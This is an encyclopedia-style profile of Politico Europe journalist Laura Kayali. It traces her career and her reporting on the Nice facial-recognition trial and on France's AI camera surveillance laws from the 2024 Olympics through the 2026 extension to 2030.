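# Laura Kayali: technology and defence journalist at Politico Europe

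## Who is Laura Kayali, and how did her career develop?

Laura Kayali is a journalist in the Paris office of Politico Europe, the European edition of the US political news organisation Politico. She covers French defence. Before that, she reported on technology policy for eight years, five of them in Brussels.

Kayali now covers France's defence policy, armed forces and weapons programmes. *Laura Kayali*, a profile for the 2025 Warsaw Security Forum, a security conference, describes her reporting from the National Assembly, the lower house of the French parliament, and from military exercises and missions. She also follows France's efforts to shape defence policy in NATO and the EU. The profile does not mention military uses of AI.

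### From Brussels newsletters to the technology beat

Kayali holds a master's degree in public and institutional communication from CELSA, a communication and journalism school in the Paris region, and a degree in international economics from EMLYON Business School. She first worked at Politico from September to December 2015, in its Brussels office, where she contributed to Morning Tech, a daily technology newsletter for subscribers to PRO, Politico's paid policy service. These details come from *Politico hires Kayali to cover tech in Europe* (Roush, 2018), a trade notice of her later return to the company.

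PRO sells detailed policy coverage to people who follow legislation for a living, such as lobbyists, officials and company lawyers. It was part of Politico Europe's business from the start. Digiday's *Politico outlines plans to ‘double in size’ in Europe* reports that the company launched with a free-standing website, paid digital subscriptions, events and a print edition, and that it earned revenue from both advertising and subscriptions. A PRO subscriber may want to know which clause of a draft law changed overnight and who asked for the change, while a general reader first needs to know what the law is for and whom it affects.

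Her next employer, the French news outlet Contexte, also wrote for specialists, covering policymaking in France and the EU largely for professional subscribers. Its co-founder and editorial director said in a Contexte staff interview that her approach came from her early career in Brussels, which convinced her that serious political journalism needs a detailed understanding of legal texts. Kayali had been a reporter in Contexte's Brussels office for about two and a half years when Politico hired her back in October 2018, so she would have joined Contexte in the spring of 2016. She started at Politico Europe on 5 November 2018, to cover technology across the continent.

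The Warsaw profile describes Kayali's technology reporting as covering "platforms, privacy and competition, among other topics". It does not name AI, but she did write about facial recognition in a 2019 article, which the computer-security survey *SoK* (2021) cites.

### The moves to Paris and to defence

The profile gives the length of each period but no dates, so the timing of both moves has to be calculated. Warsaw Security Forum (2025) places that year's conference on 29–30 September, and Kayali was already a defence correspondent by then. Her eight years of technology coverage must therefore have begun by about September 2017, more than a year before she rejoined Politico, so they include at least part of her time at Contexte.

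Kayali's eight years covering technology ended in 2023 if they began with Morning Tech in September 2015, or shortly before the conference if they began as late as possible. She therefore moved to defence between 2023 and September 2025. If she spent the first five years in Brussels and the other three in Paris, she moved to Paris between late 2020 and 2022. Both ranges are inferred from rounded figures. The earlier end of each is more likely, since she was already contributing to a technology newsletter in 2015.

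Politico was expanding in France at about the time Kayali would have moved from Brussels to Paris. Marion Solletty, then one of its Brussels journalists, oversaw the expansion in 2020, according to Talking Biz News. She then led the launch of the newsletter Paris Playbook in 2021 and developed PRO policy subscriptions for France, according to her conference biography, Les Rencontres Économiques' *Marion Solletty*.

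Océane Herrero, formerly of the business desk at the newspaper *Le Figaro*, has covered artificial intelligence, platform regulation and start-ups for Politico in Paris since 2023, according to Les Rencontres Économiques' *Océane Herrero*. The date fits the earliest estimate for Kayali's change of beat, but it does not establish that Herrero replaced her. Both may have covered technology at the same time for a while.

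## What did she report about AI as a technology journalist?

Other publications cite or describe two of Kayali's articles on AI, both about surveillance. *How Facial Recognition Is Taking Over a French City* (2019) covered tests of face-matching software in Nice. *From Napoléon to Macron: How France learned to love Big Brother* (2023) placed the AI cameras planned for the Paris Olympics in a two-century history of French surveillance.

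### Facial recognition in Nice

Biometric Update's *Regulation and safeguards for facial recognition pondered in France, China, and Jamaica* summarises a Politico report on Nice. The summary does not name the reporter, but the outlet, city and year match Kayali's article. Politico reported that Nice had more than 2,600 surveillance cameras, had tested facial recognition in February 2019 and planned to use it at two high schools. A parents' group opposed the school plan. Cisco, the American company supplying the technology, said the system relied on consent and respected students' privacy. Politico also found that the city had been enthusiastic about surveillance long before the terrorist attack there in 2016.

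The February test took place at the Nice Carnival. *Safe City Project in Nice* (Dubedout, 2020) describes the set-up. Volunteers supplied photographs of themselves or posed for new ones, which went into a database that also held pictures of missing and wanted people. Cameras filmed the crowd at one entrance. Software from the Israeli company AnyVision compared each passing face with the database and raised an alert when it found a match. The scenarios included finding a lost child and locating a "person of interest". The city planned to use six cameras on 19 and 20 February, according to The Connexion's *Nice Carnival cameras to test recognition software*.

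This kind of software converts each face into numbers that represent its features. As *SoK* explains, it reports a match when the numbers for a filmed face are close enough to those for a stored one. The operator has to decide how close is close enough. With a loose setting, the software finds more of the people on the list but also flags more strangers by mistake, so any measure of accuracy needs two figures, one for missed faces and one for false alerts.

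The cameras also scanned people who had not volunteered. The city put up information boards, and its staff gave coloured bracelets to visitors who consented. Urban Agenda for the EU (2021), which gives a favourable account of the trial, reports that the system destroyed biometric data after 0.2 seconds unless it found a match. The Connexion reported that the CNIL had given permission beforehand, but Biometric Update notes that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, did not require the city to ask for it.

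The city claimed a 100% success rate. A town hall source said the system had identified eight volunteers and flagged nobody outside the trial, according to The Connexion's *French debate on facial recognition*. One of the eight was wearing a disguise, and another had supplied a 40-year-old photograph. Dubedout puts the number of volunteers at fifty and quotes city officials as saying in August 2019 that the algorithm had recognised all of them. It had also told identical twins apart.

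Eight successes are far too few to establish an error rate. Software that missed one face in five would still have about a 17% chance of catching all eight volunteers (0.8 multiplied by itself eight times). The chance of eight hits in a row falls below 5%, a common cut-off in statistics, only when the miss rate is above about 31%, so the test could not rule out software that missed nearly a third of the people on its list. Fifty out of fifty would be better evidence, but would still be compatible with a miss rate of almost 6%.

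The absence of false alerts is just as hard to interpret without knowing how many other people walked past. If 1,000 did, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 300 false alerts for every 100,000 faces. *Reconnaissance faciale* (Rahouadj, 2026) reports that a much larger British police trial scanned 500,000 faces in six months and produced one alert, which was false. This shows that false alerts were rare under those conditions, but not how many wanted people the system missed, because nobody knows how many walked by. Nice could have measured misses, since it knew who its volunteers were, but it needed many more of them.

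The city of Nice sent a report on the trial to the CNIL in July 2019. The authority replied that the report lacked the information needed for a full evaluation, Dubedout writes, citing *Le Monde*. It wanted figures on how well the system worked and on the consequences of any bias by gender or skin colour. A sample of eight could hardly have provided the figures on bias, since each group would have contained only a few people. In November 2019 the CNIL nonetheless cited the carnival test as a legitimate use of the technology, because the subjects were volunteers and the results had no operational consequences.

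The trial was part of a wider "Safe City" project, which the mayor, Christian Estrosi, defended as a way to build up a French security industry. Thales, a French defence and technology company, led the project's consortium of fifteen companies, and a public investment bank contributed €10.9 million. Estrosi complained that France had until then looked to Israel, the United States and Asia for such technology, although the carnival software was Israeli. In December 2019 he and another mayor accused the CNIL of permanently obstructing local digital experiments and warned that France would fall behind its competitors.

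Critics objected to the project's purpose as well as to the thin evidence. The League for Human Rights and La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, feared that it would lead to mass surveillance. Martin Drago, a legal expert at La Quadrature, told Politico that companies were selling "Safe City" projects to unimaginative politicians, and that France was not debating facial recognition at all. He considered the GDPR "too vast, too vague" to provide enough protection. A CNIL representative partly agreed, telling Politico that the legal framework for public spaces was somewhat outdated.

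The school plan soon failed. In October 2019 the CNIL found that facial recognition at the gates of the two schools, in Nice and Marseille, was disproportionate. It reasoned that staff could control entry by less intrusive means, such as checking identity cards, so its objection did not depend on how accurate the software was.

*SoK*, a survey of tools for avoiding unwanted facial recognition, includes a table of government uses around the world. The table lists France under "on-street surveillance", alongside countries such as China, Russia and the United Kingdom, and cites only Kayali's article for the French entry. That entry is broader than the evidence from the carnival trial, which was short, used volunteers and involved no police operation.

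### The Olympic cameras and "Big Brother"

Kayali wrote about surveillance again on 24 July 2023, two months after France passed a law allowing AI analysis of camera footage for the Olympics. The encyclopedia entry *Mass surveillance in France* cites her article for its opening statement that mass surveillance has existed in the country for centuries.

In the article, Kayali traced France's path towards mass surveillance to its strong, centralised state, its powerful law enforcement community, a political debate increasingly focused on law and order, and the terrorist attacks of the 2010s. In this account, the Olympics were more an occasion for new surveillance than its cause. The article also uses "mass surveillance", a term used by critics of the cameras, to describe where the country was heading. "Big Brother" in the headline has the same slant, though editors often write headlines. Neither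 phrase is a statement of Kayali's personal opinion on the law.

The measure was Article 10 of Law 2023-380, of 19 May 2023. Many accounts call it Article 7, its number in the bill, and the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2023-850 DC* (2023) gives both numbers. The article authorised an experiment with algorithmic video surveillance, using footage from ground cameras and aircraft. The authorities could use the software at high-risk sporting, recreational and cultural events to guard against terrorism and other serious threats to safety (Laanstra-Corn and Sewell, 2024). The permission also covered events other than the Games and ran until 31 March 2025, more than six months after the Games ended.

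Unlike the system tested in Nice, the algorithmic video surveillance software for the Olympics needed no database of known faces. *Algorithmic Olympics* (Zatsepina and Lee Ludvigsen, 2025) describes how it analysed movement and objects in the footage for signs of trouble, such as a crowd surge, an abandoned item or people moving against the expected flow. An operator would receive an alert that a bag had been left on a platform, but not the name of the person who left it. In an early test, police ran six cameras with software from the French company Wintics at two Depeche Mode concerts in Paris, without facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *France runs AI surveillance tests at concerts ahead of Olympic deployment* (2024).

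The distinction did not satisfy opponents. Amnesty International's *France allowing mass surveillance at Olympics undermines efforts to regulate AI* (2023) warned that the law could permanently turn France into a "dystopian" surveillance state and would undermine the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, which was still being negotiated. La Quadrature objected that the software studies how people behave in public to pick out "suspicious" ones, which can affect them even if it doesn't identify them by name.

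Supporters cited the security needs of a huge event and the law's safeguards. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws before they take effect, accepted the cameras because humans would keep permanent control over the development and use of the algorithms. IAPP's *France's constitutional court approves use of AI surveillance cameras for Olympics* takes its account of the ruling from Politico but does not name the reporter, so the Politico report cannot be counted among Kayali's articles.

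### From a temporary experiment to 2030

Critics had correctly predicted that the experiment would outlast the Games. Jacobin's *France Wants to Make Olympics-Style Surveillance Permanent* (2024) reports that the new prime minister, Michel Barnier, announced a plan in October 2024 to extend the use of the cameras. Supporters in parliament then tried to prolong the experiment through a bill on transport security. The Constitutional Council struck out the extension in April 2025 because it had not even an indirect link to the original bill (La Quadrature du Net, 2025). The objection was procedural, so parliament remained free to try again.

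It did so in a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics, which France will host. One supporter argued in committee that the 2023 law had left too little time to prepare for the Paris Games, and that further testing would show what the technology could do, according to a record of the Assemblée nationale. Socialist members proposed deleting the extension in *Amendement N° CL7* (Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues, 2025), but lost. In the full chamber that December, opponents argued that private companies wrote the algorithms, that public authorities had no real control over them, and that some towns were already using such software illegally (Assemblée nationale, *Deuxième séance du mercredi 17 décembre 2025*, 2025). The Senate adopted the final text on 5 February 2026, with a new end date of 2027.

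Within months, parliament moved the date again, extending the experiment to 2030 through the RIPOST law, a broad public-order law of 2026. Under an amendment setting the new date, the permitted purposes would stay the same, according to the Assemblée nationale. Socialist members proposed an amendment to keep the 2027 date, arguing that the results of the experiment were already known. The Constitutional Council upheld most of the law on 14 August 2026, as RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026) reports, and it is now in force.

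La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) explains that the original experiment with the software covered particular events, such as matches and concerts. The law now also lets the authorities use it around buildings and public places that are especially exposed to terrorism or serious violence. Each authorisation can last up to three months and can be renewed for as long as the threat persists. La Quadrature, which campaigns against the technology, predicts that its use could become almost permanent. Much depends on which places the government puts on its list, which had not appeared when the group published its analysis in September 2026. The group also points out that the experiment's own evaluation committee had questioned how effective and useful the software was.

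### Facial recognition on police phones

None of these extensions authorises facial recognition on the cameras. French police do use it in other ways, however, and the scale became clearer in 2026, when the non-profit investigative outlet Disclose reported that officers were photographing people with their work phones and matching the pictures against a police database known as TAJ. According to Biometric Update's summary of the findings, *French police use of real-time facial recognition comes under scrutiny*, the database holds nine million frontal portraits, and only specially authorised officers may consult it, during an investigation. Disclose concluded that using it for identity checks in the street was illegal.

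La Brèche's *Les forces de l'ordre « utilisent illégalement un outil de reconnaissance faciale »* (2026) retells one of the cases. In April 2025, police in Marseille stopped Ahmed, an 18-year-old apprentice pastry chef, and photographed him. He did not have to show papers because the officers could establish from the picture alone that he was in France legally.

Disclose spoke to six people whom police had photographed in Paris, Marseille and Lyon, too few to show how common the practice is. The police's own inspectorate provided stronger evidence in 2023, when it wrote that officers "very frequently" used the database during street identity checks. Queries rose from about 375,000 in 2019 to nearly one million in 2024, but these totals include lawful searches, and Disclose could not establish how many broke the rules.

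*L'Essor de la Gendarmerie*, a newspaper about France's military police force, disputed the charge of mass surveillance. It reported that only officers with judicial authority had access to the tool, and that they had instructions in an internal memo to check suggested matches carefully and not to treat them as evidence. Disclose says the function reached police phones in January 2022, while *L'Essor* says it did so in 2025.
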